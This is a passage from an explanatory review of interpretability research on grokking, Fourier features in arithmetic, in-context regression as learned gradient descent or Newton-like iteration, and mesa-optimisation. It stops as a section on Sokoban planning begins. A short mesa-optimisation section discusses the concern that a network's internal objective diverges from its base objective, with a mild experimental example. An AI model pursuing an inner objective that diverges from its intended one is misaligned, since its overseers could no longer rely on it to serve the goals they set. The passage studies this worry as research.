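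The waves also appear in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that takes the numbers as pictures and generates a picture of the answer. The model combines periodic features using the same trigonometric identities. In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. Its embeddings formed a ring, and it found a small solution that left much of its depth unused. Skipping the attention heads in a layer from the middle third barely changed accuracy, while skipping those in an early or late layer ruined it.

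### Weight decay and efficient circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to the general rule being more efficient than the memorised table but slower to learn. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from small parameters. A network that already gets every training example right can lower its loss further by making its scores larger, and so more confident, but larger scores usually need larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. If the rule is more efficient than the table, training can therefore keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the table, even at 100% training accuracy.

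Which solution is more efficient should depend on the amount of data, because a memorised table has to grow with each new example and a rule does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested the premise by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. With more examples, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

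They then predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough subset of its original data. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero once the subset was below a threshold size. As they had also predicted, the threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay. They call this return to memorisation ungrokking. Neural networks often forget old skills when they learn new material, but here the researchers had only removed examples.

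Another result supports the theory less than it seems to. Of 200 runs near the critical size, at least six ended with the two solutions in balance and a middling test accuracy, 83% in the example shown. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it, so not finding it would not have counted against the theory.

Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, which is a problem for this account. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete for such cases. They suggest that gradient descent might itself be mildly biased towards efficient solutions, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is slower and harder to produce, but they did not test this.

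### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network grokked while the overall size of its parameters increased, so neither weight decay nor shrinking parameters can be the cause in this case.

One explanation concerns features, the quantities that a network computes from its input. Early in training, a network can often fit the data by adjusting how it combines the random features it started with. In this "lazy" phase, its output is close to *f*(*w*₀) + ∇*f*(*w*₀)·(*w* − *w*₀), where *w*₀ is the starting parameters, *w* is the current parameters, and ∇*f*(*w*₀) describes how the output responds to small changes from *w*₀. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features. If those features suit the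 task badly, it fits the training examples without generalising. The features themselves change only later, in what researchers call the "rich" phase.

The mechanism is clearest in a regression problem whose target is a quadratic function of *D* inputs. A model with fixed features needs a number of examples proportional to *D*² to generalise, while a network that learns its features needs a number proportional to *D*. Between those two amounts, a network that starts lazy, meaning that its features barely change early in training, will fit the training data first and generalise later. With very little data it never generalises, and with a great deal it generalises without delay.

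If this is right, anything that keeps the network lazy for longer should lengthen the delay. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny parameter changes are enough to fit the data, and the features hardly move. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. Adjusting this constant alone also eliminated grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. I think this is the strongest single result on the causes of the delay, because it shows how to control the delay in the network whose algorithm is known.

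In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to the size of a network's parameters. They found that training loss stays low once the parameters are large enough, but test loss is low only within a middle range. A network that starts with large parameters therefore fits its data at once and generalises only after its parameters have shrunk into that range. They used this finding to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally occur, and to remove it from arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues argue that large starting parameters are only one way of making a network lazy. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) lists others, including smaller targets and larger inputs, and treats grokking as a result of bad scaling at the start of training.

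The laziness and efficiency accounts can be combined. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards a better one. In this analysis, weight decay starts the drift or speeds it up. Without weight decay, the change tends to come later and less sharply. Laziness would then explain why the network memorises first, and efficiency would explain why a network trained with weight decay does not keep the memorising solution. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between parameter size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

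Neither account covers every case. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without a neural network. Linear regression has no features to learn, so it can't move from a lazy phase to a rich one. Miller and colleagues suggest that grokking may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

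### The geometry of the two solutions

Singular learning theory offers a more general reason for preferring the rule. Bayesian inference favours regions of parameter settings with a lower value of *nL* + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the loss in that region and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower λ should therefore be favoured once there is enough data. If grokking is a move from a complex solution to a simpler one, λ should fall as the network generalises.

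Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured it in two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimate peaked while the networks were still memorising, then fell as test accuracy rose. They computed the estimate from the training data alone, so it could in principle detect a change that doesn't show up in training accuracy.

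Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but the evidence that the rule is the simpler solution comes from the measurements, not the formulas. The simpler solution should have the lower coefficient. For a network with *K* hidden units, though, the memorising solution has a coefficient of at most *pK*/2, while the general formula for the later solution gives *K*(3*p* − 1)/2, nearly three times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first formula treats the network's first layer as frozen and the second does not, and Cullen and colleagues warn that a trained network may fall below their general value.

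The theory also does not predict when a network will switch. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the timing with a rule borrowed from chemistry, in which the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in *nL* + λ log *n*. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their waiting times varied in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. On another small task, even the direction depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. One likely reason for these weak results is that reaction rates in chemistry depend on the height of the barrier between two states, and nobody has a good way to measure such a barrier in a network.

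### Model size, data and training settings

If the delay comes from a race between memorising and generalising, it should be possible to time each separately. Song and Ye (2026) did this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* for transformers of many sizes, using division with half of the table as training data. They measured how long the models took to memorise random labels with the same information content, and how long they took to generalise on the real task.

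The smallest models neither memorised nor generalised. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, and only the largest memorised first. A lack of capacity to memorise does not explain the middle group's behaviour. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so roughly 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorise half of the table modulo 113. Models well above the equivalent size for their table still generalised immediately.

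Larger models memorise faster. Memorising time depended almost entirely on the fraction *f* of a model's capacity that the data would fill, and came to about 12 × e^(11.1*f*) epochs. By this formula, a model with twice the necessary capacity needs about 3,100 epochs, and one with ten times the capacity needs 37. Generalising also gets faster in larger models, but by less, so above some size memorising becomes the faster of the two. That size tracked the size at which all ten seeds showed a delay, although with a consistent offset. Song and Ye extrapolated their curves and predicted that no size of model would grok consistently for primes above about 168. None of the sizes they tried did so at 197 and 199. One weakness is that the timing of generalisation comes from runs in which the network may also be memorising, so the two measurements are not fully independent.

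The base in which numbers are written also affects whether the long delay appears. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. The delay appeared only when the number of distinct training integers was below a threshold, which was about 400 when the network read and wrote numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8.

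Some bases are easier than others because of how carrying works. When someone multiplies by 3 in base 6, the carry from each digit depends on that digit alone. In base 8, tripling the digit 5 gives 15, which carries 1, but an incoming carry raises the total to 16 or 17, which carries 2. A carry can pass through a chain of such digits, so the last digit of a number may affect the first digit of the answer. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted the easy bases from this property before training any of the networks being compared. As a check, replacing 3*n* + 1 with 5*n* + 1 made bases divisible by 5 the easy ones.

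Another of these experiments shows what the network does between memorising and generalising. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took a network trained for a long time on few examples, froze the half that reads the input, and trained a new output half on top of it. With only 1,000 training integers, accuracy reached 96%, compared with 27% on top of a frozen random network. During the slow phase, the network had learned features that could compensate for missing data, which fits the lazy-to-rich account well.

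Training settings can shorten, lengthen or remove the delay, so a reported number of steps means little without them. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data their networks needed compared with most other changes, and that networks generalised only when the learning rate was within a range of about a factor of ten. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation (a penalty or disturbance that discourages memorising), but Kumar and colleagues' networks did. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) targets the delay by changing the network's design, either limiting the geometry of its internal values or forcing it to combine the two inputs without regard to their order. Both changes are meant to remove the freedom that memorising requires.

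### Delayed generalisation in language models

Grokking in its original form requires a network to keep training on data it has already fitted. A language model in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, sees most of its data only once or a few times. Pretraining also doesn't hold out part of a skill such as English grammar as a test set, so researchers looking for grokking there have to decide what would count as evidence of it.

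In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They counted a pair as a "training" example if the short phrase containing the contrast appeared word for word in the model's training text, and as a "test" example if it did not. In models with 60 million parameters, accuracy reached 80% on the "training" pairs before the "test" pairs for five of the six grammatical patterns that qualified for the study. Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally showed the same lag.

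To rule out chance, they compared each lag with the lags from 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs. This does not rule out the most ordinary explanation, that phrases found in the training text tend to use more common words, which models learn first. They also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 training steps, even if it appeared only after the model had begun to answer correctly, or only in its ungrammatical version. The result shows that models handle familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but not that a general solution replaces a memorised one, the change that made the arithmetic case interesting.

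Changes inside the models are a little more suggestive. After the lag, a direction computed from the seen pairs better separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unseen pairs, and a few attention heads attended more to the word that determines the correct form. Ordinary, gradual improvement could produce both changes.

Muckatira and colleagues also review two other attempts. Lv and colleagues (2025) argue that language models learn to copy from their context in a grokking-like way, as induction heads form. Li and colleagues (2026) report grokking in large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. But they defined grokking by training loss alone and tested the models only after extra fine-tuning, so the change may not have come from pretraining. For now, there is decent evidence of delayed generalisation in pretraining, but little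 evidence that it has the same cause as in modular arithmetic.

### How language models add

The Fourier algorithm has carried over to language models better than the delay in generalisation has. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix. The position along the helix gives the number's rough size, and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 give information such as its last digit. They argue that the models add by combining two helices into a third, much as the clock algorithm combines two angles, and support this with experiments that alter the models' activations.

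Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They traced arithmetic in several language models to a small set of neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern, such as an input within a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit. No single neuron is reliable, but the combination usually produces the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a real algorithm. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum while another computes its last digit, 5.

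The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 can be described both as a heuristic and as a wave with a period of 10. McCracken and colleagues described clocks and pizzas in a similar way, treating each neuron as picking out an evenly spaced set of answers. Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons fit together as neatly as the trigonometry implies, or whether the helix is a simplified summary of a less orderly collection.

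The waves also seem to have a different origin in language models. Modular addition is periodic, so we would expect a small network to learn them from the task alone. Ordinary addition is not periodic. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on it from scratch used only slow waves, which capture rough size, and were less accurate than pretrained models, which also used fast waves to capture properties such as odd or even. Giving an untrained model the number embeddings from a pretrained one restored its accuracy, so the useful waves came from what the pretrained model had learned about numbers from text.

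## Do transformers trained on regression problems learn an optimisation algorithm?

In a regression testbed, the rule is different in every input, so the network has to learn how to work out a rule from examples, whereas a network trained on modular addition has to learn only one rule. Small transformers can do this, and the simplest ones do it with a step of gradient descent, carried out while processing the input and without changing their own parameters. Deeper transformers use a faster method. It is much less clear that language models learn from examples in a similar way, and direct comparisons so far mostly suggest they don't.

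Garg and colleagues set up the standard version of the task. For each training sequence, they drew a hidden list of 20 random numbers *w* and 40 random inputs *x* of the same length, then calculated *y* = *w*·*x* for each input (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). The transformer had to predict each *y* from the pairs before it. After training, the network can learn about a new *w* only from the pairs in its input. This is called in-context learning. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on decision trees and small neural networks, but most later work has used linear functions.

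### How many functions a network needs to see

Garg and colleagues' network was trained on 32 million hidden functions. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) investigated how few are needed. They fixed a set of *M* functions, built all the training sequences from that set, and tested the network on functions outside it. Each function had eight coefficients, each sequence had up to 16 examples, and the *y* values were noisy.

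The network can be compared with two other methods. The first stores all *M* training functions and answers with their average, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. No method has a lower training loss, but this one can only average the functions it has stored. If the training set contained only lines with slopes 1 and 3, and the examples came from a line with slope 5, its estimate of the slope could never exceed 3. The second method is ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. It doesn't use the training functions and is the best method for new ones.

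With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new functions. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Training on more sequences per function made the transformer more like the memorising method below this threshold, but more like ridge regression above it. Even with 32,768 functions, the transformer had plenty of opportunity to learn each one individually, since each appeared in roughly 3,900 training sequences.

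The base objective rewards memorising the training functions, but a network above the threshold generalises because it doesn't reach the lowest possible training loss. It learns a method that does slightly worse on the base objective and far better on new functions. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while adding or widening layers raised it. This fits the pattern in modular arithmetic, where weight decay favoured the general rule and larger models memorised more easily.

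However, transformers can also learn in the reverse order to grokking, with the general method first and memorisation later. Smaller transformers trained on up to about 1,000 functions came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away from it. The training time before this turning point grew roughly with the square root of the number of functions. A plausible reason for the reversed order is that memorising a long list of functions takes longer than learning a general fitting method, whereas in modular arithmetic the network memorised the table first.

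The threshold also rose with the number of coefficients, so we can't assume it would be 16,384 for other tasks. Nobody knows how to count the "functions" in a language model's training text, so nobody can say whether their number is above or below such a threshold.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Ridge regression describes what the network outputs, but many procedures produce nearly the same outputs. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific one. Suppose we want to fit *w* to *n* pairs by gradient descent on the squared error

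*L*(*w*) = (1/2*n*) Σ (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

The gradient is (1/*n*) Σ (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ. If we start from *w* = 0, this is just −(1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so one step with learning rate η gives *w* = (η/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The prediction for a new input *x*_q is then

(η/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*x*_q).

An attention layer can compute this directly. The layer computes a key and a value for every earlier position, and a query for the current position. It multiplies the query by each key to get a weight, then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If the keys are the *x*ᵢ, the values are the *y*ᵢ and the query is *x*_q, the total is the sum above, and the constant η/*n* can go into the layer's output weights. The only difference from a standard transformer is that this layer omits softmax, a function that makes the attention weights positive and add up to 1. Attention without softmax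 is called linear attention.

For example, the pairs could be (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line *y* = 2*x*, with a new input of 3 and η = 0.2. The attention weights are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the weighted sum of the values is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by η/*n* = 0.1 gives a prediction of 3 after one step, which is half the correct answer of 6.

A second layer can take the next step by fitting the remaining errors. After the first step the fitted slope is 1, which leaves errors of 1 and 2 on the two examples. Attention with those errors as the values adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, which becomes 4.5. A third step gives 5.25, and further steps approach 6. Each layer updates the predictions and the remaining errors, which has the same effect as updating the slope, so the network doesn't need to store the slope explicitly.

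All this shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten-number inputs. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the best learning rate for that step, on 10,000 new problems. The two made almost identical predictions, and those predictions changed in almost the same way when the new input changed. After correcting for an arbitrary scaling, they also averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, and the resulting layer worked just as well. This is much better evidence that the trained layer uses gradient descent than matching outputs, because averaging the weights of two networks that use different methods would normally produce one that works badly.

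The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the input range beyond that used in training, the errors of both rose quickly and by the same amount. In the worked example, tripling the inputs changes the pairs to (3, 6) and (6, 12). The line still has slope 2, but a step with η = 0.2 now overshoots to a slope of 9, and a second step goes to −22.5. The layer has the same problem because its learning rate is fixed in its weights and suits only inputs of about the size seen in training. Exact least squares has no learning rate and would get the slope right for both the original and the larger inputs.

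Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that, when the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, any single linear attention layer with the lowest possible training loss makes exactly the prediction derived above, for one particular η. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, which first rescales the directions to compensate. Mahankali and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which Zhang and colleagues proved that an idealised form of training reaches this optimum.

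The proof makes the finding more certain but less surprising, because a single linear attention layer can compute only a narrow family of functions. Its prediction is linear in the new input, with coefficients that are at most quadratic in the examples. Exact regression requires inverting a matrix, which the layer cannot do, and the best it can compute is one gradient step. Mahankali and colleagues found that the optimal layer still takes a step towards a linear fit even when a random neural network generates the *y* values, and they attribute this to the limits of the architecture. The single-layer result is therefore weak evidence that transformers in general favour gradient descent. Testing whether they do requires networks that are able to learn other methods.

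### Deeper networks are faster than gradient descent

von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper linear-attention networks generally did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They could match the networks with a variant they call GD++, which also multiplies the inputs at each step by *I* − γ*XX*ᵀ, where the columns of *X* are the inputs, *I* is the identity matrix and γ is a tuned number. This evens out how much the inputs vary in different directions, so that later steps can make progress in all of them. With five layers, the match required a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, and simply averaging the trained and constructed weights now worsened performance. The evidence that the trained network and GD++ use the same mechanism is therefore weaker here than for one layer.

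Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied ordinary 12-layer transformers, with softmax, on Garg and colleagues' task. They argue that these networks use a second-order method, which takes account of the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Their main example is the iterative Newton method. It builds up an estimate *M* of the inverse of *S* = *X*ᵀ*X* (here each row of *X* is one input) by repeating

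*M* ← 2*M* − *MSM*,

and then uses *MX*ᵀ*y* as the coefficients.

In the worked example, *S* = 1² + 2² = 5 and *X*ᵀ*y* = 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. If Newton's method starts from *M* = 0.1, both methods begin with a prediction of 3:

| Prediction for *x* = 3 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3.000 | 4.500 | 5.250 | 5.625 | 5.813 |
| Iterative Newton | 3.000 | 4.500 | 5.625 | 5.977 | 6.000 |

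At each step, gradient descent halves the error, while Newton's method squares the relative error. Gradient descent would need 16 steps to get as close as Newton's fifth prediction.

To see which pattern a transformer follows, Fu and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a new output layer to the activations after each of its 12 layers. This gave them 12 successive predictions for every problem. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match this progress, and some single layers advanced the prediction as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps did.

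They then made the inputs vary 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half, choosing new directions for each sequence. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge on this data, because a learning rate small enough for the steep directions is very slow in the flat ones. The transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same as on the easy data. Its twelve layers can't contain 2,000 plain gradient steps, so this result rules out the simplest version of the gradient-descent account for these networks.

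Fu and colleagues measured how fast the transformer's predictions improve from layer to layer. Several algorithms could improve at that rate, so the results do not establish that the network uses Newton's method in particular. They acknowledge this, noting that another second-order method, BFGS, fits the layers in a similar way. They also proved that a transformer can run *k* Newton iterations in *k* + 8 layers, but their construction runs one iteration per layer and the trained network seemed to run three, so the proof does not describe what the trained network was doing. They did not test their account by altering the network's activations.

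The two accounts overlap. GD++ already corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can converge as fast as a second-order method by approximating the inverse indirectly. The evidence fits an iterative method that uses curvature, whether it is classed as gradient descent or as a second-order method.

Architecture matters too. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a limited memory. It did much worse than the transformer and fitted recent examples better than early ones, behaving more like gradient descent on one example at a time.

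Some small transformers may not iterate. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes a network with linear attention that fits a line with a slope and an intercept using a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the answer directly. Gradient descent needed four steps to reach comparable accuracy, and the network seemed too small to carry out that many. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the gradient-based account to classification, where the output is a category, arguing that transformers use a version of gradient descent that rescales each step.

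The same paper cites a 2024 result that should make us cautious about all of these identifications. Researchers built inputs to mislead one fitted model and tried them on others. The attacks transferred poorly from transformers to classical regression algorithms, and even between transformers that differed only in their random seed. Two systems running the same algorithm should be vulnerable to the same inputs, so a transformer can match least squares very closely on typical data and still do something different on unusual data.

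### From labelled pairs to next-token prediction

In all of these experiments, researchers trained the network directly on the skill they then studied. Language models instead learn to predict the next token, and the ability to learn from examples appears along the way. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to this in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* by training transformers to predict the next value in a sequence. In the simplest case, each value was a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a hidden matrix and adding noise gave the next one. The matrix was different for every sequence, so the network had to estimate it from the values so far.

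Such a sequence has no labelled pairs, so a network that runs a regression internally must first construct them by joining each value to the previous one, giving an input and a target. The researchers found evidence of this in standard transformers with softmax attention. After training, a linear probe could recover the previous value almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position, and the first layer attended mostly to the current and previous positions. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, so that a good prediction required a longer history, the first layer carried more past values forward. This joining step is also the first half of the copying mechanism in induction heads.

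For the later layers, the evidence is best in the simplest networks:

- A single layer of linear attention, given the joined pairs directly, learned one gradient step almost exactly.
- In networks with six such layers, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and lose almost nothing. However, they found the resulting formula convoluted and could not connect it exactly to their proposed algorithm.
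- In standard transformers with seven layers, the error fell with longer sequences in almost the same way as seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the network.

Probes gave further support. They recovered both the next value and the curvature-corrected inputs more accurately from activations in deeper layers, though probes alone can't show that the network uses either. The researchers also replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy it. When the input vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first barely changed the loss, so the later layers of a standard transformer behaved roughly as the theory of linear attention assumes.

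Training doesn't always lead to gradient descent, even in a single layer. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified case with no noise and a convenient choice of starting weights. They proved that the trained layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent if the first value of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, such as a normal distribution with independent entries. They also proved that without a condition of this kind, the layer generally does not perform ordinary gradient descent. When the first value comes from a standard normal distribution, the layer learns the gradient step but still does not predict the next value correctly.

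### Does this count as mesa-optimisation?

Both papers led by von Oswald call these networks mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search guided by an internal objective, which a single attention layer fits poorly. The layer computes one weighted sum, compares no alternatives and never calculates the squared error. The researchers use the squared error in their derivation, but one could describe the same layer without it, as a sum of the known *y* values weighted by how closely their inputs line up with the new input.

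Deeper networks have a better claim to be called optimisers, because each layer starts from a candidate answer and improves it. Neither these networks nor ordinary gradient descent compares two candidates. Gradient descent just follows the slope of a loss, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimiser when it trains a network. It would be odd not to count the same procedure when it runs inside a network, even though the number of steps there is fixed. The regression experiments don't settle the harder question of whether the objective is represented in the network in any sense beyond being built into the update rule.

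*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical survey, describes the possibility that transformers learn "an optimizer, not only an estimator". An estimator is any formula that turns data into an answer. For linear regression, an optimiser and an estimator can give the same predictions, so "learned optimisation" is the safer description here because it covers both.

One of the 2023 experiments gives a mild example of the worry behind the term, that a network's own objective may differ from the base objective. von Oswald and colleagues took a transformer trained on sequences and gave it a regression problem, written as *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂ and so on. It improved with more examples, but less than it should have. In training, every value depended on the one before, so the network fitted every neighbouring pair. In the regression problem, this included predicting *x*₂ from *y*₁, although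 the two are unrelated. With *n* examples, there are *n* − 1 of these false pairs. The network fitted the data well, but to an objective that suited only the training sequences. Adding a trained separator token between examples reduced the problem considerably.

This network is still very different from the systems that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Its objective measures only how well a small linear model fits the current sequence, and the network has no way to plan or act towards any other goal.

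### Evidence from language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task, which the constructions and the regression experiments support. The second is that the weights of real language models, trained on natural text, make the two equivalent for any well-defined task. Shen and colleagues argue that evidence for the first claim does little to support the second.

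Their most important objection is that the networks in Garg and colleagues' study and the 2022 experiments were trained only on regression problems in a fixed format, then tested on more of the same. Ordinary text contains few sequences like that. The 2023 experiments with next-value prediction only partly address this objection, because a single simple rule still generated each whole sequence.

They also object to the constructed weights. In a language model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion parameters, the 2022 construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero. The real matrices are far less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match, which weakens the objection because much denser matrices can do the same computation. A better objection is that the construction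 includes the factor η/*n*, which depends on the number of examples, with no explanation of how a language model would arrive at the right value for each prompt.

Shen and colleagues then compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMA-7B. They gave the model one to eight examples of a classification task, such as sorting news stories by topic, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The two methods differed in accuracy and in which tokens the model assigned high probability. On the news task, for instance, reordering the examples in the prompt changed the model's ten most likely tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave only 42% accuracy on that task, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

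Unlike batch gradient descent, which averages over its examples, the model is also sensitive to their order. When the researchers rearranged the eight examples in a prompt, the model's predictions changed considerably, and more than those of two variants of gradient descent that process examples in sequence. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent. The model could still approximate it, since a transformer that reads from left to right may implement any method imperfectly.

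These comparisons are limited because fine-tuning changes the language model's own parameters, whereas in the regression experiments gradient descent acts on a tiny linear model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only the value matrices of a single layer, but they could not search everywhere such an inner model might be. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting a language model is like fine-tuning it, but weaker evidence against a hidden regression in a few of its layers.

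The main evidence that learning from examples in a prompt resembles fine-tuning came from Dai and colleagues (2023), who reported that the two change a language model's activations in much the same way. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, rechecked this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and found a flaw in one of the measures. The measure rescaled the activations before comparing them, so two unrelated random changes of a suitable size would score 0.25, which is higher than the average of 0.187 for the actual comparison.

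With the flaw corrected, the average similarity fell to about 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The researchers also ran the comparison on an untrained model, which can't learn from examples. It scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. On a second measure, based on the model's attention, the trained model scored higher on three of the five, so the results are slightly less one-sided than the researchers' summary of them.

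Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the comparison. Each layer of a prompted model can depend only on the layers before it, whereas the change fine-tuning makes to a layer also depends on the layers after it, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. When they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with a version that updates each layer without using later ones, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They stress that their criticism does not apply to the regression experiments, where "gradient descent" refers to fitting a small inner model and the problem of later layers often doesn't arise.

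### Building the optimiser in

Designers can also build a regression solver into the network instead of relying on training to discover one. von Oswald and colleagues designed a replacement for attention, the mesa-layer, that treats the keys as inputs and the values as targets. At every position it finds the matrix that best maps the earlier keys to their values, with a small penalty on large entries, and applies that matrix to the current query. Ordinary linear attention would need many layers to approach this solution. On their synthetic sequences, a network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed every other model they tried, including standard transformers with seven attention layers. The original layer was slow to train because it had to process positions one after another, which made poor use of parallel hardware.

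*MesaNet* (2025), by a group that again included von Oswald, removed much of this drawback. It computes the solution with a fast iterative solver, which lets the layer process blocks of a sequence in parallel. The researchers trained language models of up to about a billion parameters and compared them with other recurrent designs, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, which also keep a fixed-size memory regardless of text length. MesaNet predicted text better and scored higher on benchmarks, especially those that require long context, but it needed more computation to generate each token.

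That is good evidence that a least-squares solver is a useful component of a language model, but not that ordinary transformers contain one. The 2023 paper presents the mesa-layer partly as a test of the hypothesis, reasoning that if transformers already solve such problems slowly over many layers, a layer that solves them at once should help. But the layer could help just as much if ordinary transformers don't solve them this way. To show that a standard language model runs a regression on its prompt, researchers would have to find the inner model in its activations, change it, and confirm that the predictions change as the theory requires.

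## Do networks trained on puzzles and board games learn to plan?

The best-studied Sokoban network plans, in the sense that it works out a long series of moves in its activations and then carries them out. A strong chess network also computes some future moves before it chooses the current one. When researchers edited these internal moves, each network's behaviour changed as expected. Such evidence is still missing for regression inside language models. It is less clear whether either network searches in the full sense of comparing plans by how well they serve a goal. Most evidence of planning in language models concerns a single word chosen slightly ahead of time.

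### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes until each one is on a target square. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. A greedy player can ruin a level long before anything looks wrong, so researchers use the game to test planning.

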